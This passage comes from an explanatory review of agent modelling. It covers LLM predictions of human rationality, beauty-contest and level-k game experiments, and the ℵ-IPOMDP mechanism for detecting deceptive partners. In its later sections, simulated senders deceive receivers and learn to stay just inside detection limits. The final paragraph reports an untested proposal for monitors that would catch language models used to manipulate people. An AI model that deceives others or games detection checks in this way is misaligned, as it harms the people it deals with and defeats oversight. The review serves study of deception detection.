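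Some simple tasks do not meet the condition. In a three-by-three grid that Hong and colleagues describe, moving up is the best action if the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

The two-option example meets the condition as long as Δ has a maximum. The error is large because the machine's model is far from correct. With β = 1, the model predicts that someone with a Δ of 4.2 will pick A 98.6% of the time, but the actual figure is 70%. A machine that assumed a β of 0.21 instead of 0.2 would infer a Δ of 4.0, which is close enough for most purposes.

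The limit can be too loose to be useful, though. When people choose erratically, their choices reveal little about the reward, so c is small and the limit is high. Hong and colleagues also derive a limit on D for a short-sighted person. In one of their test environments, the machine assumes a discount factor of 0.98. If the person's factor were 0.9, the formula would allow a D of over 1,000, which rules out almost nothing. The experiments are therefore better evidence that moderate errors do little harm.

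In those test environments, a simulated person crosses a small grid to reach a goal whose value the machine has to infer. The person can stop at a safer place worth 1, must avoid lava, and has a 30% chance of moving in the wrong direction. Hong and colleagues made the person either short-sighted or overconfident about moving in the intended direction. In three versions of the grid, the error in the inferred value grew gradually as the person became more biased. They found a similar pattern in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. There, the machine has to infer the pad's position from the player's actions.

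The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a network to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then changed the machine's model of the player in steps, from a near-perfect player to the imitation. The closer the model came to the imitation, the more accurately the machine inferred the landing pad's position.

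Each of these experiments has only one unknown number, and all ten players share one imitation. Hong and colleagues also measure the error in the inferred reward, not what a machine would lose by acting on it. They explain that the loss depends on the environment where the machine later uses the reward, and that some environments magnify small errors.

### What language models expect of people

Engineers can't read β directly from a language model, so researchers have to ask it for predictions. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) gave five language models 9,831 choices between gambles, such as a certain $5 or a 50% chance of $10. At least 15 people had answered each problem, and the researchers asked the models what a participant would choose.

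They then compared the predictions with people's choices and with a simple rational rule, which picks the gamble with the higher expected value (each prize multiplied by its probability, added up). These are the correlations when the models reasoned step by step before answering:

| | Correlation with the rational rule | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
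| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| People | 0.48 | – |

GPT-4o's predictions matched the rational rule almost exactly, while people's choices followed it much less closely. The results were similar when the researchers asked what proportion of people would choose each gamble, or told the models to choose as if they were participants. When asked to predict monkeys' choices instead, GPT-4o made predictions that were less rational and closer to people's actual choices.

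Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' predictions followed the rational rule less closely but still matched people's choices poorly. The correlation between GPT-4 Turbo's predictions and people's choices was 0.60, compared with 0.64 when it reasoned first. Its answers looked like a mixture of rational predictions and predictions that ignored the probabilities.

Liu and colleagues also tested the opposite inference, from a choice to a preference. Someone who takes one sweet and turns down a pair of others probably likes that sweet more than someone who turns down only one. The models compared 47 such choices in pairs, and the researchers combined each model's answers into a ranking. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation with people's of 0.97 for sweets and 0.87 when the items were electric shocks.

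People's rankings were close to a rational model's, because people also tend to assume that others choose rationally. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is why a language model's account of human behaviour can seem convincing even when the model predicts it badly. If they are right, people who check a model's predictions by intuition may overlook the error.

None of this shows what a model would lose by acting on its predictions. Suppose a model orders stock for a shop and predicts that all 100 customers will choose the better-value product. It orders 100 of them, but only 60 customers choose that product, so the shop is left with 40 unsold items. The same exaggeration would cause no loss if the model only had to predict which product would sell better.

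The five models date from 2024, and later results mostly concern how models themselves choose. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, maximise expected gains unless their instructions say otherwise. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) surveys fifteen comparisons of language models and people in strategic settings, and finds that the models were generally fairer, more cooperative or closer to Nash equilibrium than people.

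A model's behaviour is weak evidence of what it predicts others will do, since it may cooperate because its training rewarded agreeable answers. But if newer models still predict people's choices in much the way they make their own, as GPT-4o did, they will probably still overestimate how rational people are.

### The beauty contest

In a beauty contest game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the number closest to a fixed fraction of the average wins. (The name comes from Keynes's comparison of investors with people who try to guess which faces others will find prettiest.) Suppose the fraction is two thirds. If everyone else picks at random, the average is about 50, so the best guess is about 33. A player who expects others to reason this far picks 22, and one who goes a step further picks 15. If players aren't limited to whole numbers, the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone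 to pick 0.

A player can also expect others to reason to different depths. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) gives a formula that covers this case. A player who expects 40% of the others to pick at random and 60% to pick 33 will expect an average of about 40, so their best guess is about 27.

Zero is a poor choice against most people. In the experiments that Rosemarie Nagel published in 1995, with fractions of one half and two thirds, nobody picked 0 and only 6% picked a number below 10. To do well, a player has to judge how deeply the others reason.

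In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) gave five language models 16 versions of the game from earlier experiments with people. They described the opponents to each model and collected 50 answers per version, without feedback between games. They conclude that models tend to see their opponents as more sophisticated than human players do. HSE University's press release, *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, goes further, claiming that the models often end up "playing 'too smart' and losing".

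The models usually picked lower numbers than people, which is not a mistake in itself because the winning number is also lower than the average. The table below gives results for four versions with 18 players. The winning number is what a player should pick if the other 17 have the same average as the people in the original experiment.

| | Students, one half | Students, two thirds | Economics students, two thirds | Game theory audience, two thirds |
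|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's average | 27.1 | 36.7 | 29.3 | 19.0 |
| Winning number | 13.1 | 24.0 | 19.2 | 12.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.7 | 16.2 | 20.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.2 | 14.9 | 23.3 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4o | 20.4 | 22.0 | 26.1 | 20.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.6 | 22.2 | 23.7 | 21.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.0 | 2.8 | 15.9 | 0.7 |

Llama guessed too low in all four versions, which fits the press release's claim that language models overestimate their opponents. The two GPT models guessed too high in three of the four, as if they expected people to reason less than they actually did. Claude was close to the winning number twice. The claim therefore holds for only some of the models in this game. Averages also can't show how often a model would have won, because in a group of 18 someone else's guess is often closer.

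All five models adjusted their guesses to their opponents. When the fraction was one half, GPT-4o guessed 9.4 on average against opponents who had scored well on a test of careful thinking, and 22.8 against opponents who had scored badly. For Gemini, the averages were 0.1 and 16.6. But the prompt also described each model as having the same skills and intelligence as its opponents, so a model may have guessed lower because it was playing the part of a clever person, not because it expected clever opponents.

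The exact guesses also depended on the prompt's wording. When the researchers rephrased it with synonyms, GPT-4o mini's average guess against students in the two-thirds game rose from 22.2 to 33.5, and its guesses against the careful thinkers were no longer clearly lower.

The two-player version requires no model of the opponent. The lower of two numbers is always closer to two thirds of their average, so 0 never loses. Yet against economics students, the five language models averaged between 19 and 26. The models failed to analyse the rules, and predicting the opponent better would not fix that. People often make the same mistake. In an earlier experiment, only 10% of students and 37% of the audience at academic conferences on decision-making picked 0.

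*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) found that people picked significantly lower numbers against language models than against other people. Picking lower numbers would work better against a model like Llama 4 Maverick than against one like GPT-4o.

Adjusting during play is a different task from adjusting to a description, and GPT-5 managed it in the letter-choosing game that Sohail and colleagues used. But *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) reports that models playing rock-paper-scissors and the prisoner's dilemma applied familiar human rules of thumb, such as changing strategy after a bad result, more rigidly than people do and responded less to changes in the game. Even reasoning models sometimes failed to find a good strategy.

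### Games without a textbook answer

The beauty contest has been a standard experiment for decades, so language models have probably been trained on many analyses of it. A model that picks 22 against students might be recalling how students play or what a textbook recommends. *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (2025) disguised the description of the two-player game for this reason.

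*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) cites two recent findings that support the objection. Models did much worse on randomly generated games than on well-known ones, and they kept playing the standard strategy after researchers changed the payoffs so that it was no longer best.

Zhang and Sarkar therefore designed a new game and altered three existing ones. In the new game, five players sit in a ring and each asks for between 1 and 20 points. A player gets a bonus of 10 for asking for exactly 3 less than the neighbour on the left, and a bonus of 3 for asking for exactly 7 more than the neighbour on the right. A player who doesn't think about the others asks for 20. One who expects both neighbours to ask for 20 asks for 17, and the next two steps of reasoning lead to 14 and 11. The best reply to 11 is 18, because 18 plus the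 bonus of 3 is more than 8 plus the bonus of 10. The full sequence is 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13, so each number corresponds to one depth of reasoning, and a model can't find the right one just by subtracting 3 each time.

A player who misjudges the neighbours' depth of reasoning can earn much less in this game. Suppose both neighbours ask for 17. The best reply is 14, which earns 24 with the bonus. A player who overestimates the neighbours by one level expects them to ask for 14, so asks for 11 and earns only 11. A player who underestimates them by one level asks for 17 and earns 17. Both players would have earned more by ignoring their neighbours and asking for 20.

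The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B against opponents at ten depths of reasoning. In one condition, the prompt described the opponent's depth. In the other, the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past moves and had to infer the depth from them. These moves came from a softmax rule with three reliability settings. In the ring game, an opponent whose best move is 14 plays it about two thirds of the time at the highest setting, but less than 10% of the time at the lowest.

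When the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned, the models generally reasoned to the right depth, even in the unfamiliar games. When they had to infer the opponent's depth from past moves, their accuracy fell sharply, and by different amounts in different games. The drop occurred even at the highest setting, where the moves contained enough evidence to identify the opponent. Models did considerably better when their written reasoning explicitly considered how the opponent thinks.

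Zhang and Sarkar found that the language models made mistakes by reasoning the wrong number of steps, not by working out the best reply incorrectly, so they planned well with a wrong model of the opponent. This also weakens the objection about recall, since the language models could not have looked up the sequence for the ring game. They may still rely on memory of published results in the beauty contest. The study measures how often a language model's move matched the correct depth of reasoning, not how many points it lost through mistakes.

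### Pairs that reason at incompatible depths

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, measured the harm from such misjudgements in cooperative tasks. They built agents from Llama 3.3 70B and fixed how deeply each agent reasoned about its partner. An order-0 agent treats its partner as part of the environment, like a DoM(–1) agent. An order-1 agent assumes that its partner is order 0, and an order-2 agent assumes that its partner is order 1. Mu and colleagues call a pair aligned if the two orders differ by exactly one, so two agents of the same order are misaligned.

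In the simplest task, two agents repeatedly choose A or B, and each scores 5 points when their choices differ. Suppose both have just chosen A, and each can see only the other's last choice. An order-0 agent switches to B. An order-1 agent expects its partner to switch, so it stays with A. A pair with one agent of each order therefore succeeds immediately. Two order-0 agents keep switching together, and two order-1 agents each wait for the other to switch.

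An order-2 agent expects its partner to stay, so it switches, just as an order-0 agent does. Success in this task depends on whether the two agents do different things, and a deeper agent has no advantage.

The researchers ran every pairing 30 times in five settings. The table gives the range of averages across pairings:

| Task | Aligned pairs | Misaligned pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A or B, last choice visible (points out of 75) | 75 | 0 |
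| A or B, totals of past choices visible (points out of 75) | 75 | 0–22 |
| Passing each other on a grid (steps, limit 30) | 5.9–6.1 | 23.4–30 |
| Passing on a narrower grid (steps, limit 30) | 7.1–8.1 | 29.9–30 |
| Making soup in an Overcooked kitchen (steps, limit 100) | 44–51 | 84–100 |

In the first task, two agents that chose by coin toss would average 37.5 points, so misaligned agents do worse than agents with no model of each other. The loss here clearly comes from the wrong prediction, because each order-1 agent in a pair expects its partner to switch and the partner never does. If one of them expected its partner to stay, it would switch, and both would start to score.

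However, the researchers imposed these orders and did not let the agents revise them. The experiment shows how much harm a mismatch can do, but not how often mismatches arise when language models are free to reason as they like. The tasks also make the effect easier to produce, because they are symmetrical and leave little room for compromise.

The effect was much weaker when Mu and colleagues added a third option and made the model's choices more random. Misaligned pairs then averaged between 35 and 66 points, and aligned pairs between 47 and 74. One aligned pair, of orders 1 and 2, scored less than the 50 points that random play would earn. Mu and colleagues made both changes at once, so the result doesn't show which mattered more.

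They also built an adaptive agent that predicts its partner's next move in three ways, one for each order, and counts the mistakes each order makes. One version always uses the order with the fewest mistakes so far. It scored between 70 and 75 points with every fixed partner in the A-or-B tasks, but two copies of it scored 0 together because they switched at the same time. Another version picks an order at random, favouring those with fewer mistakes. Two copies of it averaged 68 points when they could see only each other's last choice, and 64 when they could see totals.

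In Overcooked, the researchers also paired agents of different designs. The two adaptive agents averaged 48 and 49 steps to finish, compared with 56 to 65 for fixed-order agents. But a conventional agent trained by reinforcement learning with a population of partners also averaged 49, without explicitly reasoning about what its partner was thinking.

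## Detecting a wrong model and limiting the damage

An agent that switches between several models of its partner, as Mu and colleagues' adaptive agent does, can work out which one predicts best, but that model may still be bad. Albrecht and Stone make the same point about Bayesian agents, whose probabilities rank the models they consider without showing whether any of them is correct. Training with varied partners can improve an agent's models before it meets a new partner. During play, the agent can test its models against what the new partner does, or choose actions that lose little if its models are wrong.

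### The ℵ-mechanism

Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026, first posted in 2024), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, gave the DoM(0) receiver such a test. The ℵ (aleph) stands for the partners that an agent cannot model. The receiver only has to notice that none of the types it knows would behave as such a partner does, even if it doesn't understand what the partner is doing. The paper compares this to guarding an ant colony against a parasite that looks like an ant, which the guards could still detect by noticing that it eats but never works.

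After each round, the receiver runs two checks on every type of sender on its list. The first asks whether the offers are typical of that type. If a sender's offers don't depend on what happened earlier, the receiver can compare frequencies:

|f(a) − p(a)| ≤ δ · p(a)

Here f(a) is the share of rounds in which the sender has offered a, p(a) is the probability that this type would offer a, and δ sets how large a difference the receiver tolerates. The condition is very hard to meet early in a game. A random sender makes each offer with probability 1/11, but after one round its only offer has a share of 1, so δ would have to be at least 10 for the condition to hold. Alon and colleagues therefore let δ change from round to round.

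Frequencies also ignore the order of the offers, which matters because a threshold sender's offers depend on earlier replies. For such cases, the receiver simulates 200 series of offers from each type and compresses them with gzip, a file compression program. Gzip replaces repeated passages with references to earlier ones, so a repetitive series shrinks more than a varied one. The receiver compresses the real series too, and a type passes if the real compression ratio lies between the δ and 1 − δ percentiles of that type's simulated ratios. This range covers the middle 80% of the simulations when δ is 0.1 and the middle 40% when δ is 0.3.

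The second check works the same way, but on the receiver's total reward. The receiver simulates what it would have earned with each type and sees whether its actual total lies between the ω and 1 − ω percentiles of the simulated totals.

If a type fails either check, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game, on the assumption that a sender's type never changes.

### A deceiver's first three offers

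Consider the deceiver that offers 0.4 once and 0.1 from then on. Suppose that ω is 0.1, the temperature is 0.1, and the receiver accepts every offer. These are the totals it should expect from a random sender:

| Round | Offer | Receiver's total | Range for a random sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 to 2.2 |

The first offer eliminates both threshold types, because a threshold sender opens with 0.3 or less at least 95% of the time. In the third round, the total falls below the range for a random sender, so no type is left, a result that Bayes' rule alone would never have produced.

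A more generous deceiver could offer 0.4 in every round. Its total would stay inside the range for all 12 rounds, but gzip would shrink the series far more than nearly all the simulated ones, because a random sender would almost never repeat itself so often. The deceiver could pass both checks by varying its offers around an average of 0.4. In principle it loses nothing by doing this, because it can give an extra tenth in one round and take it back in another. So the reward check, rather than the gzip check, forces it to give more. In the simulations, the reward check was also usually the first to fail, except when its range was wide.

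### When no type is left

As long as at least one type remains, the receiver plays as before. The published algorithm keeps the checks separate from the receiver's belief, so ruling out a type doesn't lower the probability the receiver assigns to it. Read literally, the algorithm would let a receiver keep planning for a random sender it had already ruled out, if a threshold type remained.

When the receiver has ruled out every type it knows, it switches to a policy that ignores its beliefs. In a zero-sum game it uses minimax, choosing the action with the best worst-case result. In the game with two payoff matrices, a DoM(1) row player loses 2 points per round to a DoM(2) column player that recognises its deception. Once the row player notices that the column player's choices fit no type it knows, it picks the row with the higher minimum payoff. In matrix 1 this is the top row, which earns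 at least 0, while the bottom row can lose 2. The column player responds by picking the middle column, and both score 0 from then on.

Minimax does not help the receiver in the ultimatum game, because the sender's worst action is to offer nothing, and the receiver then earns 0 whether it accepts or refuses. The receiver instead follows a grim trigger, a policy of permanently ending cooperation after one violation. Once triggered, it refuses every remaining offer. Alon and colleagues based the idea partly on a model of the trust game in which an irritated player stops cooperating.

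Refusing an offer of 0.1 costs the receiver money, so a sender would have reason to doubt the threat if the receiver could reconsider. But the refusal is automatic, and the DoM(1) sender can simulate the receiver well enough to predict this.

### Effects on deceptive senders

Alon and colleagues simulated 25 combinations of δ and ω with a random sender and with DoM(1) senders at both thresholds. In the two combinations they illustrate in detail, the checks reduced the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's, in one case by more than 40%. In the earlier example, where the sender kept 10.5 and the receiver got 1.5, a 40% fall would take the ratio from 7 to 4.2. A lower ratio doesn't necessarily mean the receiver earns more, because a refusal costs both of them money.

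The sender with a threshold of 0.1 still poses as a random sender, but it varies its offers and makes some higher ones. It has learned to stay inside the limits, which the paper describes as an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people aim at it. When the sender would lose more than it gains by staying inside the limits, it makes an offer that ends the cooperation. In one illustrated game, this happened after six rounds. Without the checks, the receiver gets a reward of about 0.1 per round from this sender. The best combination doubled that reward, while some others cut it by more than half.

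The sender with a threshold of 0.5 has less room to adapt. If ω is 0.1, it has to give away about 4.6 over 12 rounds to keep the receiver's total inside the range for a random sender. This leaves it a gain of 1.4 above its threshold, compared with 4.5 if it could deceive the receiver freely. If ω is 0.3, it has to give away 5.4 and gains only 0.6. In the simulations, this sender stayed in the game only when both parameters were 0.1. Otherwise it soon provoked the permanent refusal, and the receiver averaged less than 0.1 per round. The sender also lost heavily, which is the purpose of a deterrent, but the receiver would have earned more if it had never noticed the deception.

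A threat helps the receiver only if the sender responds with a better offer, and the checks leave the sender few ways to make one. Suppose a sender with a threshold of 0.5 stopped deceiving and offered 0.4 in every round. It would gain 0.1 per round and the receiver would gain 0.4, so both would be better off than after a breakdown. But the mechanism punishes any behaviour that isn't on its list, including a fair split, so the receiver would sooner or later refuse this deal too. The first offer is too high for a threshold sender, and the series is too repetitive for a random one.

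Alon and colleagues discuss the related case of a partner that gives more than the receiver expects. They suggest changing the response so that the receiver can return the generosity, but warn that the generosity could be part of a trick, like the witch's hospitality in *Hansel and Gretel*, and that the receiver should be ready for a last-minute betrayal.

### False alarms

The same checks often wrongly reject a sender that really is random. With ω at 0.1, the receiver keeps the random type after one round only if the receiver's total is between 0.1 and 0.9. A random sender opens with 0 or 1 in two games out of 11, and the receiver then rules out the correct type immediately. An opening offer of 1 is also far too high for a threshold sender, so the receiver would accept the entire endowment in the first round and refuse everything in the remaining 11 rounds. Alon and colleagues point out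 that a designer could avoid this absurd result by having the check respond only to low totals.

With ω at 0.3, the range after one round is 0.3 to 0.7, which excludes six of the 11 possible opening offers. The receiver also repeats the checks in every round and never reinstates a type, so a random sender has many chances to fail and cannot recover once it does.

In the simulations, the probability of wrongly refusing a random sender was below 50% when both parameters were 0.1, and rose to almost 100% at the strictest settings. Even with loose settings, the receiver's average reward from a random sender fell from the expected 0.5 per round to about 0.4. Alon and colleagues call the mechanism overly aggressive and conclude that no setting is best against all three senders. A receiver that mostly meets random senders would earn more without the mechanism.

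Alon and colleagues describe the result of such false alarms as paranoid-like behaviour. In an earlier version of the paper, they stress that this explanation does not require over-mentalising. A DoM(0) receiver can't represent a schemer, so it has no theory of what its partner is planning. It has set its limits too narrowly and treats ordinary chance variation as a violation. The receiver then breaks off a harmless relationship, to its own detriment, and nothing its partner does afterwards can reverse this. Its behaviour is closer to what most people would call paranoia than that of the over-mentalising receiver, which accepts low offers without protest.

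When none of the types fit, the mechanism assumes the cause is the partner's depth. But a threshold sender could also fail the checks because its temperature is higher than the receiver expects or because its preferences aren't on the list. To soften the reaction, Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no result with a measure of how well each type fits. Erratic partners would still be difficult, because the receiver can't easily tell a deliberate departure from an accident.

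The paper describes its parameters inconsistently. In its algorithm, a larger ω narrows the acceptable range, which makes the reward check stricter. Most of the results match this, but two passages treat a small ω as the strict setting. One of them attributes the doubling of the receiver's reward to tight limits produced by a small ω, so it is unclear whether tight or loose limits worked best there. A larger δ makes the gzip check stricter but the frequency check looser. The text also reports 50 runs per combination, while a caption to the same results reports 20. With so few runs, small differences between neighbouring settings could be due to chance, but chance could hardly explain refusal rates of almost 100%.

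### Statistical tests of an agent model

Albrecht and Stone describe earlier agents that tested their models during play by comparing a partner's predicted action frequencies with the average over a window of recent rounds. Because older rounds drop out of the window, a partner that behaved oddly at first can regain an agent's trust.

A statistical test can help the learner that considers only partners who cooperate in 50% or 80% of rounds. If its partner has cooperated in 70 of 100 rounds, Bayes' rule makes the learner more than 99% sure of the 80% type. But a partner of that type would cooperate in 70 or fewer rounds only about 1% of the time, so a test at the usual 5% level rejects it. The test rejects the 50% type even more clearly. This gives the learner good evidence that neither type is right, but doesn't identify the right one.

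A single measure can miss an obvious pattern. A partner that strictly alternates between cooperation and defection, for example, has the same average as a type that cooperates with 50% probability. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy proposed a more flexible test in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (2015). Their method scores the observed actions in one or more ways, such as by their probability under the model, and combines the scores into a test statistic. During the interaction, it learns how this statistic would vary if the model were correct, and it rejects the model if the observed value is too unusual. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) says that the learned distribution becomes correct as the interaction continues, but this guarantee is about long interactions, and 12 rounds may be too few to benefit from it.

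Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's test requires little computation and works with any model that predicts actions, whether or not the model includes beliefs about beliefs. The gzip check needs 200 simulated series for each type, which take little computation for threshold senders but would take much more for partners that plan ahead and model the agent in turn. However, their test doesn't determine what an agent should do after it rejects a model, while the ℵ-mechanism includes a response.

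Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's test is passive, meaning that the agent doesn't choose actions to examine its model, and they show that this can be a drawback. For example, if a learner with a wrong model of tit for tat always defects against it, both this test and the ℵ-mechanism would eventually accept the model, because only exploration could reveal the mistake. Alon and colleagues acknowledge that their framework lacks this kind of exploration.

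### More depths and learned depths

An agent can also reduce the risk of a wrong model by considering more kinds of partner, as in the mixture of reasoning depths that Camerer, Ho and Chong proposed. The mixture helps a receiver that reasons deeply to recognise a simple sender, but it doesn't protect an agent from a partner that reasons more deeply than it does.

Alon and colleagues suggest adding such a mixture to their framework, because the ℵ-mechanism also fires when a partner is too simple. Suppose a DoM(2) receiver considers only random and DoM(1) senders, and meets a threshold sender. The low opening offers would soon fall outside the range for every type it considers, and the receiver would start refusing everything. If it had not yet accepted a low offer, the threshold sender would respond to these refusals by offering more, but the receiver would refuse those offers too and earn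 nothing, despite having detected its mistake. If it also considered threshold senders, it could recognise the sender and accept a good offer.

A designer can add types to the list to prevent false alarms, but each one also gives a deceiver another type to imitate. The receiver gives up on its model only when every type has failed, so a deceiver needs to resemble just one of them.

*Model-Based Opponent Modeling* (2021), by Yu and colleagues, describes an agent that learns to adjust how deeply it reasons about its opponent. Before play, the agent trains with opponents that are also learning, and uses this experience to build a model of the game's environment and a basic prediction of the opponent's behaviour. During play, it updates the basic prediction whenever it sees what the opponent does. It then uses the environment model to imagine how the opponent would respond if the opponent expected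 the agent to act on that prediction. This gives a prediction one level deeper, and the agent can repeat the step to add more levels. It mixes the predictions from all levels, starting with equal weights and updating the weights by Bayesian reasoning.

The method doesn't require a programmer to know the opponent's depth in advance, but it needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment and extra computation for every level. Like other Bayesian probabilities, the weights can strongly favour one level even if none of the levels predicts the opponent well. Continual learning partly compensates for this, because the basic prediction can adapt to behaviour that no level would have produced. But Alon and colleagues note that an opponent that knows how the agent learns can manipulate what the agent learns.

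### Replies that limit the loss

If an agent can't be sure its model is right, it can choose a reply that gains something if the model is right and loses little if it is wrong. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, developed such a method for poker. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) summarises their finding that programs designed to exploit one opponent did so very successfully but played poorly against others.

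One solution is the restricted Nash response. The agent assumes that its opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays rationally, knowing that the agent assumes this. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes how to turn this assumption into a modified game, where a random draw that only the opponent sees decides whether the opponent must follow the model or can play freely. The restricted Nash response is the agent's part of a Nash equilibrium in this modified game. When p is 0, it is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and when p is 1, it is a best response to the model.

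In a zero-sum game, a rational opponent is also the most harmful one, so the method maximises

p · G − (1 − p) · W

where G is the average gain against the modelled opponent and W is the average loss against the most harmful one. Take rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. Suppose the model predicts that an opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Working out the best strategy for each value of p gives three cases:

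| Weight on the model, p | Agent's strategy | Average gain if the model is right | Largest average loss if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Each move one third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

The middle strategy achieves two thirds of the possible gain at one third of the risk. In general, no other strategy with the same worst-case loss can gain more against the model, because such a strategy would have a higher value in the formula. This guarantee is much firmer than the ℵ-mechanism's, and it holds from the first round, before the agent has seen enough to test its model.

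The agent still has to choose p, and setting it too high brings back most of the danger. A later method by Johanson and Bowling, the data biased response, sets the weight separately for each situation, according to the agent's confidence in its model there. An agent could also lower p whenever a statistical test gives evidence against its model. It would then shift gradually to safe play, unlike the ℵ-mechanism, which relies on the model until the last type fails and then abandons it entirely.

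A guaranteed minimum payoff has little value in games where players can gain by cooperating. A receiver in the ultimatum game can't guarantee itself more than 0, because the sender may never offer anything. If the receiver planned mainly for that possibility, it would learn nothing about how to bargain with a reasonable sender. A cook in Overcooked would have the same problem if it planned for a partner that wanted to ruin the soup.

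### Tests beyond small games

Johanson and colleagues tested their method in two-player Texas Hold'em, a far larger game than those Alon and colleagues use. The resulting strategies still exploited their intended opponent and were much more robust than best responses.

Finding such a strategy for a large game takes a lot of computation. *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* (2014) reduces this by randomly sampling possible courses of play, but the program still computes the strategy before the game begins. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (Milec, Kubíček and Lisý, 2021) finds robust replies during play, looking only a limited number of moves ahead, as many strong game-playing programs do. It shows that existing robust methods fail when combined with limited look-ahead in the obvious way, and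 proposes a correction. The resulting method can respond to strategies it has not seen before, and it did better than earlier methods against the poker program SlumBot. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* continues this work in large games with hidden information.

The journal version of *ℵ-IPOMDP* tests the mechanism only in the ultimatum game and the game with two payoff matrices. Both games last 12 rounds and give a player at most 11 actions. Alon's summary of his research, *Theory-of-Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* (2026), presents the framework as a way to deter capable agents from deceiving others. Alon told AIhub that theory of mind might have to be combined with something that doesn't model minds.

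Alon and colleagues also propose applying the idea to language models used to manipulate people. A monitor would compare a model's output with the output expected in that context, and could block the person responsible if the two didn't match. The researchers have not tested this. In the ultimatum game, the receiver can simulate everything a known sender might do, because there are only 11 offers and a few types. A monitor for conversations would need a comparable account of how an honest speaker talks. If it were as strict as some of the simulated receivers, it would block many honest users.
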